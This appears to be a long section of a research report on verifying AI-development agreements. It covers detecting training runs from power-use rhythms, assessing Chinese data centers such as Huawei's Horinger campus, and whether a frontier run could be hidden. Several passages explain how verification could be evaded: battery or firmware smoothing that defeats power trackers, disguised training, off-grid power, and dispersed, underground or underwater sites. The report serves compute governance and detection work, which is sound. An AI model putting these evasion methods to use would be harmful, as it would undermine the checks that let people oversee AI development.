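The best field evidence comes from Dominion Energy, the main utility in Northern Virginia. Vanfretti (2026) describes power swings that engineers noticed at a substation serving a data center after a local line outage. A longer record showed that the load itself was cycling, though the swings had first looked like a grid stability problem. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026) report in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* that the record covered about a year and that the load cycled at roughly 0.40 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds.

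A training run with fairly long steps could look like this from outside. The record shows that a rhythm in the tracker's range can pass through a site's power equipment to the grid, but the frequency alone doesn't prove that the site was training a model. Kimpson and colleagues found a cycle of 0.31–0.45 Hz on their A100 that came from the chip's own power-management system. Such systems should run independently on different chips, so their cycles should largely cancel out across a large site. That makes synchronized computing a likelier explanation for the swings in Virginia.

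Another case from Dominion's grid shows that regular power oscillations don't always come from training. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) analyzed oscillations of 14.7–14.8 Hz that came from a data center. One episode lasted nearly two hours, and sensors detected it over a wide area, according to Mughees and colleagues. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the owner confirmed the cause was in the site's backup power equipment. When several sites share a connection, grid operators generally can't tell which one is mainly responsible for an oscillation, according to Mughees and colleagues.

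Sensors far from the site have recorded much larger events. On July 22, 2026, a power line fault caused about 3,800 MW of data center load in Northern Virginia to switch to backup power. The grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 Hz to 60.092 Hz. Ting, a sensor company, describes disturbances that spread within seconds across the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of the eastern United States. The largest voltage swings were limited to Virginia and Maryland.

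If the effect scales proportionally, the 30 MW swing in the earlier example would change the grid's frequency by about 0.0007 Hz. The real effect would be smaller, because the swing reverses before the frequency has time to move much. Normal frequency fluctuations are many times larger. A gigawatt-scale run would have more effect, and Ko and Zhu's simulations suggest that the grid could amplify power swings that repeat at close to one of its natural frequencies. Still, no one appears to have published a case in which distant sensors identified a training run.

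More records from real sites would help. According to NASPI (2026), a group that promotes grid sensors, participants in a March 2026 webinar on the sensors were asked about AI training data and replied that data center waveforms are "very hard to come by". A report summarized by the Department of Energy recommends combining phasor units with sensors that record the full electrical waveform. Utilities would use them to check that large customers keep their power swings within limits, but the same data could reveal the rhythm of a training run.

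### Other loads with a steady rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated five loads that weren't training, including a non-AI program that repeats the same calculation, a power controller that switches back and forth, and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. They tested whether three classifiers that use more features of the power record than the path score does could rule these loads out. All three classifiers labeled all five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

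A faster facility meter wouldn't solve this problem if the loads draw power in the same pattern. An inspector could ask the operator to explain the rhythm, then check a sample of chips with cable probes. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of rhythms that come from a site's own hardware, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments.

An agreement might allow a site to fine-tune models or carry out small training runs, which also produce a rhythm in its power use. The tracker can detect that rhythm but can't determine how much computing is behind it.

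### Batteries and power smoothing

Operators have good reason to remove the rhythm even if they have nothing to hide. Large swings can disturb the grid and strain generators, so some utilities limit them. Southern Company, which supplies much of the southeastern United States, caps power variation between 0.1 and 5 Hz at 10 MW, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. The 100 MW job in the example would exceed that cap, with a main swing of about 17 MW above and below the average. The operator of a similar 1 GW job would have to reduce the swing by about 94%.

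*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) lists three ways to smooth the load. Operators can schedule the computing more evenly, use chip firmware that limits how fast and how far the power falls, or install batteries or capacitors in the racks. *EasyRider* takes the last approach, so that the power drawn from the grid changes only gradually.

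If a battery between the chips and the meter absorbed the whole swing, the meter would record a flat load and the tracker could not detect the training run. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't simulate it. Partial smoothing may hinder detection less than the reduction in megawatts suggests, because it also shrinks the site's other variations at similar frequencies, and the tracker measures the peak relative to those. A large site that only just met Southern Company's limit might therefore still have a recognizable cadence.

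An inspector could respond by moving the meter to the chips' side of the battery or putting one on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge at the training cadence to cancel the power swings. Either is fairly simple when one battery room serves a whole building, but storage inside the racks would require many more meters, much closer to the chips. Firmware that keeps each chip's power steady is harder still to counter, because it leaves no unsmoothed supply to measure.

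Developers can deliberately disguise training, but in small-scale experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguises increased the computing needed to train a model by 93–267%.

### Runs with a slower rhythm, or none

Some of the largest training runs may have a cadence below the tracker's range. For most of its training, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, processed about 16 million tokens per step. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per step. Meta's 16,384 H100s each performed about 400 trillion useful operations a second, so a step took about six seconds. The resulting cadence of about 0.17 Hz is below the tracker's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. Shorter pauses within each step might still have been detectable.

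Finding slow training steps means searching lower frequencies, which Kimpson and colleagues say would require longer frames. A 16-second frame contains fewer than three six-second steps, too few for a sharp peak. But slow steps are easier to measure. A one-second average would preserve about 95% of the main swing in a six-second cycle, so a cheaper meter might be enough for the largest runs.

Reinforcement learning could be harder to detect from power use, because the chips may spend minutes generating answers before each update. The time between updates would also vary with the answers.

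Splitting a run between sites that rarely exchange results wouldn't necessarily remove the rhythm, because the chips within each site may still synchronize at every step. If the chips never waited for each other, they would have no common rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one loosely synchronized run, and their three classifiers recognized it in 47%, 59% and 100% of windows.

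## Observing data centers in China and other closed jurisdictions

Outsiders can't install power meters at Chinese data centers, and can seldom read the kind of utility filings and permits that describe American ones. Chinese reporters and residents are also less free to ask who is building what. But foreign satellites can photograph the sites without China's permission, and Chinese officials and companies publish a lot about their data centers.

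### What replaces permits and utility filings

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial and local project approvals | Location, developer and intended equipment | The developer may never build the project |
| Procurement notices | The machines that a public body wants to buy | The supplier may deliver something else, or nothing |
| Local governments' completion notices | When a building was finished | They don't usually cover the chips inside |
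| Company announcements and state media | Owner and claimed size | Vague units, and a motive to exaggerate |
| Academic and technical papers | What a company trained, and on how many chips | They rarely give the location |
| Chip supply estimates | A rough limit on the national total | No addresses |
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling and signs of operation | No view of the chips or their use |

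Government plans also narrow the search. In 2022 Beijing launched the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program, which names eight regions as data center hubs, including Inner Mongolia. Xinjiang isn't one of them, but *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the nonprofit C4ADS, finds that data center construction there has accelerated since the program began.

Official totals are harder to use. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) puts Inner Mongolia's computing capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, nearly four times what it was less than two years earlier. (A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.) This capacity equals that of about 183,000 H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit calculations, or 367,000 if it refers to 16-bit ones. Chinese totals can also include ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers.

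Company claims can be just as vague. According to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026), Envision Group has completed what it calls the world's largest "single-unit" AI computing facility. Satellite images can show whether the building is finished, but "single-unit" isn't a standard measure of size.

Technical claims can be more informative because they sometimes describe the workload. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If each chip needed about 1.5 kW, as Huawei's chips at Horinger seem to, the cluster would draw about 75 MW. A single site of that size would need cooling equipment that satellites could photograph. However, the claim doesn't include a location, and Meituan could have spread the chips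 over several sites.

Chinese sources can also become inaccessible. In 2023 CNKI, the country's main database of academic papers, cut off many foreign institutions' access to its dissertations and conference papers. Investigators have good reason to save copies of what they find.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, was public knowledge from the start. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and satellite images show that they demolished villages on the site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) tried to determine how much AI computing the campus holds. Their study for Epoch AI was part of a broad search of China's main data center hubs.

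The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The North zone's buildings have few cooling towers, and one has no visible cooling, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling on their roofs. Epoch AI used its cooling model to estimate their combined IT power at 286 MW.

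Not all of that is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) counts three of the four buildings as operational because images show some of their fans moving. One also had what looked like water vapor above its towers. The local government announced a completion filing for the fourth around September 23, 2026, and Epoch AI allows three more months for Huawei to install the servers. It also assumes that the racks are 76% full, the reported average for the surrounding development zone. This leaves 170 MW of IT power in operation.

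Cottier and Bye estimated the chips in each building from what Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B across all the buildings. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing capacity of an H100. The combined capacity is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000.

They compared the result with Huawei's total sales. By the end of March 2026 the company had sold an estimated 907,000 910C chips, so Horinger would have taken about 12% of them. That share is plausible for a flagship site, but the comparison only confirms that enough chips existed. The 76% occupancy figure is a more serious source of uncertainty because it is an average for the whole zone. If the three operating buildings were full, they would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

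Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. The confidence range for Horinger's capacity alone gives a range of 3% to 13%. Epoch AI's latest estimate for Colossus 2 is higher, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which lowers the central figure to 5.5%. The exact percentage is therefore much less certain than the conclusion that Horinger is far smaller.

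Comparing Horinger with Colossus 2 by power alone would be misleading. Horinger uses about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.85 kW at Colossus 2, because Huawei's chips are less efficient. An analyst who applied Colossus 2's ratio to Horinger's 170 MW would estimate 200,000 H100-equivalents, about two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate.

The finding also doesn't show how much computing capacity China has in total. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but many smaller ones could add up to far more. Chip supply is a better guide to the total. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

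China also imports chips. According to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, Beijing allowed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in January 2026 to order about 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. An H200 has about the same computing capacity as an H100, so the full order would have about five times the capacity of Horinger. But the chips may not all have been delivered, and MERICS notes that US security reviews have reportedly delayed some exports. Smuggled chips add further uncertainty. *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026) describes evidence that some ended up at a data center in Shanghai.

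### How the buildings differ

An analyst used to American sites could misjudge a Chinese one from above. At Horinger, the backup generators are inside an enclosure, so there is no open row of long boxes to count. The buildings also have three stories, so their floor space can be up to three times their roof area.

Operators in China and the United Arab Emirates often put substations indoors. A Federation of American Scientists study suggests several possible reasons, including noise, air cooling and the use of gas-insulated equipment. The same study estimated the power of a substation at Colossus 1 from its ground area. Gas-insulated equipment fits the same power into much less space, so this method would underestimate the power of a substation that uses it, even if the analyst recognized the building as a substation.

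Most of what outsiders know about Ajman, the UAE site where images contradicted the builder's schedule, comes from those images and the company's announcements. To check the announced 100 MW, outsiders would need a clear view of the finished cooling equipment.

### Three investigations based on documents

Investigators have also searched Chinese documents for data centers, with very different results:

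| Investigation | What the documents establish | What was only planned or requested |
|---|---|---|
| Strider and SCSP, June 2025 | The existence of 207 AI data centers or projects, 106 of them at least partly operating | 101 of the projects, and later phases of some operating sites |
| C4ADS, May 2026 | Contracts and equipment specifications, and at least four China Telecom data centers in Xinjiang | Some of the equipment in the specifications |
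| Bloomberg, July 2025 | Approvals for 39 data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai, and construction at one site | More than 115,000 Nvidia chips |

Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) looked for sites that Chinese sources describe as an "intelligence computing center" or "supercomputing center", so it might have missed projects with blander names. It reports more than 750,000 petaflops of computing capacity, but more than half of that (395,000) belongs to projects that companies or governments had only announced.

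Even the other 350,000 petaflops overstate what was running in early 2025, because the figure counts every phase of a site as soon as the first one opens. It also adds together figures for different numerical precisions. The 94 operating sites with a known capacity average about 3,700 petaflops each, or 3,800 H100s if most of the figures are 16-bit. Most of these sites were therefore probably far too small for a frontier training run. The report also gives the number of sites covered by the total as both 170 and 184, but its breakdown adds up to 168.

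Strider sells intelligence on foreign companies and relied partly on its own private data. Its partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works to strengthen American competitiveness in AI, and the report calls on the United States to match the "urgency" of China's strategy. Both organizations gain from a large total, although the report explains why its figure is so far above China's official target.

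**C4ADS.** Kondi reviewed about 420,000 projects that authorities in Xinjiang had approved and picked out those that mentioned data centers. The records are specific about equipment. For example, a vocational school's $113,000 surveillance contract lists graphics cards and 15 face-recognition terminals by model. The graphics cards are a consumer type that US export controls didn't cover, and nobody would train a frontier model on them.

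The report is strong evidence about who builds and uses data centers in Xinjiang, but it doesn't measure their computing capacity. Kondi warns readers not to extrapolate from the two case studies. C4ADS investigates security and human rights abuses and recommends tighter US controls on China Telecom, so it had a reason to choose cases with links to the police and military, and it says openly that it did.

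Bloomberg reporters combined investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. According to The Decoder's account of the Bloomberg investigation, the 39 planned sites were expected to use H100 or H200 chips, which the United States didn't allow companies to sell to China at the time. About 70% of the computing capacity was to go to one complex near Yiwu, a small city in the Gobi Desert. That would be about 80,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's current estimate for Horinger.

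Bloomberg confirmed that there was a construction site at Yiwu, but the documents didn't explain where the chips would come from. The headline of a later Asia Business Daily article, *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, implied that China already had the chips, but the article said they were "scheduled" for installation and that China might not be able to get them. Bloomberg has less stake in US policy than the other two, though a news organization also benefits from a striking number. Eighty thousand H100s would need about 120 MW of IT power, so later satellite images could show whether anyone installed enough cooling for them.

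### Announced, built and used capacity

Estimates of China's total data center capacity depend heavily on what they count. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published figures differ by a factor of 15. Their own database for SemiAnalysis lists more than 24 GW of existing capacity, about 20 GW of projects with a date, and another 30 GW that companies have only announced. Together, these total about 74 GW, roughly three times what exists. The figures cover all data centers, not just those for AI.

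A lot of the existing capacity is idle. Everlyn and colleagues describe high vacancy rates and fierce price competition, alongside a shortage of space for AI. This can happen because the industry originally built for many small customers. Cottier and Bye note that modern AI servers tend to need more than ten times the industry-average power for the same space, so a hall full of empty low-power racks can't take them without new power and cooling equipment.

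This evidence comes from a company that sells the underlying data, and its public summary doesn't give a national vacancy rate. Horinger offers a more specific example of how capacity shrinks at each stage:

| Stage at Horinger | IT power |
|---|---|
| What the cooling at the four finished buildings could support | 286 MW |
| The same buildings, allowing for empty racks | 216 MW |
| Buildings that appear to be operating | 170 MW |
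| Average power in use, if Horinger is typical | 102–136 MW |

The last row assumes that Horinger averages 60–80% of its capacity, Epoch AI's general figure for large AI data centers. No public measurement confirms this. Shortages of chips or customers could push the true figure lower, and observers couldn't detect the difference just by seeing that the fans are moving.

Fast construction makes outdated estimates a bigger problem. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100 MW data center in under 12 months. An analyst who checks a region only once a year could miss a data center's entire construction.

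### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies also use data centers in other countries, which images of China don't show. Everlyn and colleagues expect the largest Chinese cloud companies to double the capacity they lease abroad between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW. That implies they lease about 2 GW today, or 12 times the IT power now operating at Horinger, although not all of the leased capacity is for AI. The estimate also excludes hundreds of thousands of GPUs that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers.

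Capacity rented abroad can provide more computing per megawatt, because data centers outside China can use Nvidia's newest chips. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 100 MW of IT power abroad would supply about 118,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 48,000 at Horinger.

The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* argues that researchers have a reasonably good idea of how many chips China makes and buys, but not of how much compute Chinese companies rent through the cloud. Cloud providers may track the total, but according to the essay, none is known to share it with the public or the US government.

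Even the owner's nationality can be hard to establish. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two California-based Nvidia customers have Chinese ownership. In satellite images, their data centers would look like any other American site.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 may produce better records. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. It also requires a license for such chips in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Exporters who use the exception must report the transactions.

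BIS (2026), the US agency that enforces export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips to China. License applications and exporters' reports should tell the agency much more about who uses these sites. The public probably won't see most of these records, because US law generally keeps export license applications confidential. The rule also gives Chinese customers a new reason to hide who they are, so the records could miss some of the most important cases.

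### Limits on commercial images

Governments can restrict how detailed commercial satellite images are. A 1996 US law bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are sharper than those available from foreign companies. In practice the limit was 2 meters per pixel until 2020, when regulators changed it to 40 centimeters. A 5.5-meter cooling fan is less than three pixels across at the old limit but about 14 at the new one, so the change made it possible to count fans.

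US licenses also allow the government to stop satellite companies, on national security grounds, from photographing an area or selling images of it. Customers can lose access too. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's use of commercial images supplied through a US government program.

No such restriction prevented the Horinger study, which used a high-resolution image that the American company Vantor captured in August 2026. China makes the work harder in a different way, by requiring online maps to use altered coordinates, which are typically off by a few hundred meters. An analyst who copies a location from a Chinese map into a satellite viewer without correcting it may look at the wrong building.

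### What intelligence agencies may know

Intelligence agencies can get sharper satellite images than the public can, intercept communications and recruit people inside Chinese companies, so they could know which chips a site holds and what it is training. How much they know isn't public. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate.

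The few official estimates that are public aren't reassuring. *China's ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul*, an account of Bloomberg's investigation, reports that none of the people the reporters consulted knew of the plan to put so many advanced chips in Xinjiang. Two senior Biden administration officials thought China had about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips. Even the low end of Epoch AI's later estimate, for the end of 2025, is 290,000 H100-equivalents.

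Timing may explain part of the gap, since the Biden officials had left office by January 2025 and smuggling continued after that. The officials may also not have seen the best intelligence, or may not have been free to share it.

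## Whether a frontier training run could be hidden

Researchers disagree about whether anyone could hide a frontier training run, meaning one as large as those behind the most capable current models. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, writes that data centers of that size use too much power and space to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten are less sure. The argument that hiding one is impossible has six premises:

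1. Frontier training needs a very large number of chips.
2. The chips draw a great deal of power.
3. They have to be close together.
4. Outsiders find sites of that size.
5. Outsiders recognize those sites as AI data centers.
6. Outsiders can show that the chips are training a model.

If the first five are true, nobody can keep a frontier-scale AI data center secret. The last one matters because a developer could also carry out a forbidden run at a known site.

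### Chips, power and patience

Suppose a training run needs 10²⁷ operations. That is about twice the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run in late 2025, in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* The longer the developer is willing to wait, the fewer chips it needs. The table uses Parshall's assumptions that each H100 performs about 790 trillion useful operations a second and requires 1.6 kW of facility power.

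| Length of the run | H100s needed | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 162,000 | 260 MW |
| 4.5 months | 107,000 | 170 MW |
| 2 years | 20,000 | 32 MW |

A patient developer can therefore manage with far fewer chips. But at the current pace of progress, a run that takes longer than about 4.5 months isn't worth starting, because someone who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. A developer would have the most reason to hide a run if an international agreement were slowing progress, and Rahman calculates that a two-year run would become worthwhile if the slowdown were large enough.

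Chips also deliver about 1.6 times more computing per watt each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 in three years. A run of any fixed size, such as one at a limit set by treaty, is therefore getting easier to hide. But the computing used in frontier runs has grown faster, at about fivefold a year according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If the length of these runs stays the same, their power needs roughly triple each year, which makes them harder to hide.

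### Spreading a run over distant sites

Developers can already split a run between sites, but this hides the run only if each site is small. Epoch AI sketches a 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fiber. The run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site, and the network would add less than 1% to construction costs. But each site would still have at least 300 MW, about 30 times the size at which satellites are thought to detect data centers reliably.

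Much smaller sites would probably have to use ordinary internet connections, which are too slow for the usual way of training. DiLoCo and related methods get around this by exchanging results far less often. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that these methods become more effective as models get larger.

Results from actual runs are promising, but the runs were small. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) found that eight loosely linked groups of chips at Google could train models of up to 9 billion parameters about as well as the standard method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way across four US regions without a loss of quality.

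*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest completed training run over the public internet. Participants, who could join or leave at any time, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It did slightly better than a similar-sized Llama 2 model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), and slightly worse on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). Meta trained the Llama model on nearly twice as much text, but released it in 2023. Rahman puts Covenant-72B's training at 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of Grok 4's.

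Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the company Macrocosmos later trained a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, across five US data centers at about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one place. The company stopped the run early, after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B processed.

It is uncertain how much efficiency a frontier-scale run would lose by being split up. Epoch AI calculates that splitting a run among eight groups has the same effect as losing a third of the computing. If the loss kept growing at the same rate, a run across 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a run in one place.

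Rahman simulated training runs spread across sites with at most 16 H100-equivalents each, the largest that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need nearly 5,000 such sites and $3.8 billion of hardware. The resulting model would be about as good as one trained at a single site with a fifth as much computing, which is roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4. These figures are a large extrapolation, because the simulator relies on experiments with at most 16 groups of chips. Parshall adapted the same simulator, assuming faster connections and a smaller penalty for splitting the work, and estimated that the same run would need about 300 sites, or 131 if each site had more memory.

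Epoch AI doesn't expect internet-based projects to reach the frontier this decade, mainly because they will struggle to gather enough chips. The forecast offers less reassurance about governments, which could supply the chips themselves.

### What a dispersed run leaves behind

A dispersed run avoids the large buildings and cooling equipment that satellites can see, but leaves other evidence. Somebody has to buy the chips, and a less efficient run needs more of them. Parshall estimates that a 16-chip site would draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 homes, and need a technician about once a year. Internet traffic would probably be a poor clue, because Rahman expects each site to need no more than an ordinary household connection.

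Using more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 commercial and industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity to mask a 16-chip site. If inspectors choose among them at random:

Chance of missing every hidden site = (1 − share of candidates inspected)^(number of hidden sites)

If there were 131 hidden sites, inspecting about 2.3% of the candidates would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. That would take about 2,650 inspections a year for two years, less than a tenth of the number the US workplace-safety agency carries out annually. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 hidden sites, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance.

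These figures assume that inspectors always recognize the chips when they visit. If they recognized them only half the time, they would need twice as many visits. The figures also assume that the government wants to find the run, so they apply mainly to runs hidden by companies and other private groups, not by the government itself.

### How small a site can escape notice

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if the owner doesn't try to hide them. Sites quickly become harder to find below that size, and one with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter container with nothing distinctive outside.

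Outsiders can miss larger sites if the operators conceal them. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. In the earlier example, the two-year run uses 20,000 chips, which is well within this range, and the 4.5-month run uses 107,000, which is just above it.

There is little evidence for these thresholds. The 10 MW figure depends mainly on one test of Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten describe concealment as under-investigated, so the upper figure of 100,000 is closer to an informed guess than a measurement. Researchers can't easily improve on it by studying known sites, because successfully hidden sites are missing from the sample.

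The thresholds could be too high or too low. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than the public can, while a determined government may be able to hide larger ones. Chip sales also limit the size of a hidden run, though more loosely, since only on the order of a million H100-equivalents seem to be unaccounted for.

### Disguised and underground sites

An ordinary industrial building may be the easiest disguise because, as Teague and colleagues point out, deliveries and workers attract little attention there. But a large site would need a host that uses a lot of electricity. Parshall assumes that hidden computing would be noticeable if it used more than a fifth of the host's power, so a 20,000-chip site would need a host that draws at least 150 MW. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States draw that much power, and all are in heavily documented industries,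 such as oil refining and steel. Such a short list would be very useful to an American inspector but less useful to a foreign one, because a government that is hiding a site could also falsify its industrial statistics.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid power a fairly simple way to defeat power monitoring at any size, and Parshall's estimates don't account for it. But the generators need fuel, and a gas turbine's hot exhaust shows up clearly in thermal images.

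Underground sites hide the building and, unlike underwater ones, are fairly easy to maintain. Teague and colleagues suggest that a state could pass off the construction as mining or civil engineering. The operator would still have to move the heat to the surface or to a body of water, and the equipment for doing so could reveal the site. Seismic sensors might also pick up vibrations from underground cooling machinery. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the sensors have to be near the site, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. The two researchers don't estimate how large a site would have to be for the sensors to detect it.

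### Underwater sites

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a frontier model on the seabed, with 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150–200 MW. They assume 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each. This would be far larger than Microsoft's Project Natick, whose main trial was a single pod with 864 servers that drew 240 kW.

Seawater would make the heat hard to detect. The rise in water temperature is roughly:

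Temperature rise in °C = heat in MW ÷ (4.2 × cubic meters of water flowing past each second)

In a calm lake, about 52 cubic meters of water a second might flow past the site, and 150 MW of heat would warm it by about 0.7°C. In summer, when only the top layer mixes, the rise could reach 2.4°C. Coastal currents are usually much faster, so in most places the rise would be less than 0.3°C, within the sea's natural variation.

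Underwater microphones might detect the hum of the site's transformers from 5 to 20 km away. But ships and wind farms produce the same tone, and the microphones would probably have to be inside the country's territorial waters. Teague and colleagues also allow for an error of 15 decibels in the estimate, which is about a thirtyfold difference in sound power.

The construction of underwater pods would be easier to spot by satellite, because few shipyards could build pods that withstand the water pressure. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills.

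Maintenance may be the biggest obstacle to hiding a training run underwater. Servers in Microsoft's Natick pod failed at about an eighth of the usual rate on land, but nobody could repair those that did. Faulty optical connections often interrupt large training runs, and Teague and colleagues don't expect a sealed pod to prevent these faults. The operator would need either a lot of spare equipment or regular visits by ships, which satellites could see. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to choose an underground or disguised site. That seems right, although their comparison rests on rough calculations, not field tests.

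### Recognizing the site and its workload

The owner of an AI data center could describe it as an ordinary cloud site or a cryptocurrency mine, so finding a large building doesn't establish what is inside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, though this is probably an undercount. The estimate for data centers above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000. Inspectors could realistically visit all the sites above 10 MW and look at the chips, if the owners or their governments let them in.

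The weakest step in the argument is showing that the chips are training a model, because outsiders usually can't tell without access to the site. A power meter could detect training, at least in simulations. The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found escaped a day of monitoring in 13% of runs. But if there are no inspectors, a developer could carry out a secret run in a publicly known data center without hiding anything physical.

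### Combining several methods

Because every method has gaps, most proposals for verifying an international agreement combine several. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. The table shows their results for Wasil and colleagues' 2024 study, Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and Scher and Thiergart's report.

| Method | Wasil and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
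|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitoring of power use | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intercepted communications or hacking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Register of chip locations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Financial intelligence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interviews or human intelligence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

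The proposals mostly agree on the methods but differ in emphasis. Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips instead of data centers, because outsiders may not reliably find every relevant site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, a hidden site could use only chips made earlier, so inspectors would have to search for a fixed stock of aging chips. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, so that a violator who gets past one still has to get past the others.

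The benefit of combining detection methods depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of four methods has a 50% chance of finding a hidden site within a year. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. But suppose half of all hidden sites are well hidden, so each method has a 20% chance of finding any one of those and an 80% chance of finding any one of the rest. Each method still finds half of the sites overall, but together they find only 79% of all sites and 59% of the well-hidden ones.

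Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and power monitoring as independent ways of detecting a site. That assumption is reasonable if the owner takes few precautions. A state that put a site underground and off the grid would weaken both methods at once, so the chance of finding it would be lower than that assumption implies.

Informants can add more independent evidence, because staff can report a site even if it is underground. If 200 people knew about a site and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. But fear of punishment could keep them all silent. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups but not against states, and considers registers of chip locations more useful against states.

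Inspections can resolve uncertainty that other methods leave, but inspectors need to know where to go. Rahman cites nuclear inspections between the United States and Russia, at 18 a year, as a precedent. If inspectors chose 18 of 1,325 large data centers at random, they would have only a 1.4% chance of visiting any particular one.

Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter a violation. Parshall gives the condition under which a rational developer would take the risk:

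Chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 20% chance of being caught is enough to deter the developer if the penalty is four times the gain, but the chance has to be at least 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from a model, and only sanctions if other countries found out, might well consider the gain that much larger than the penalty.
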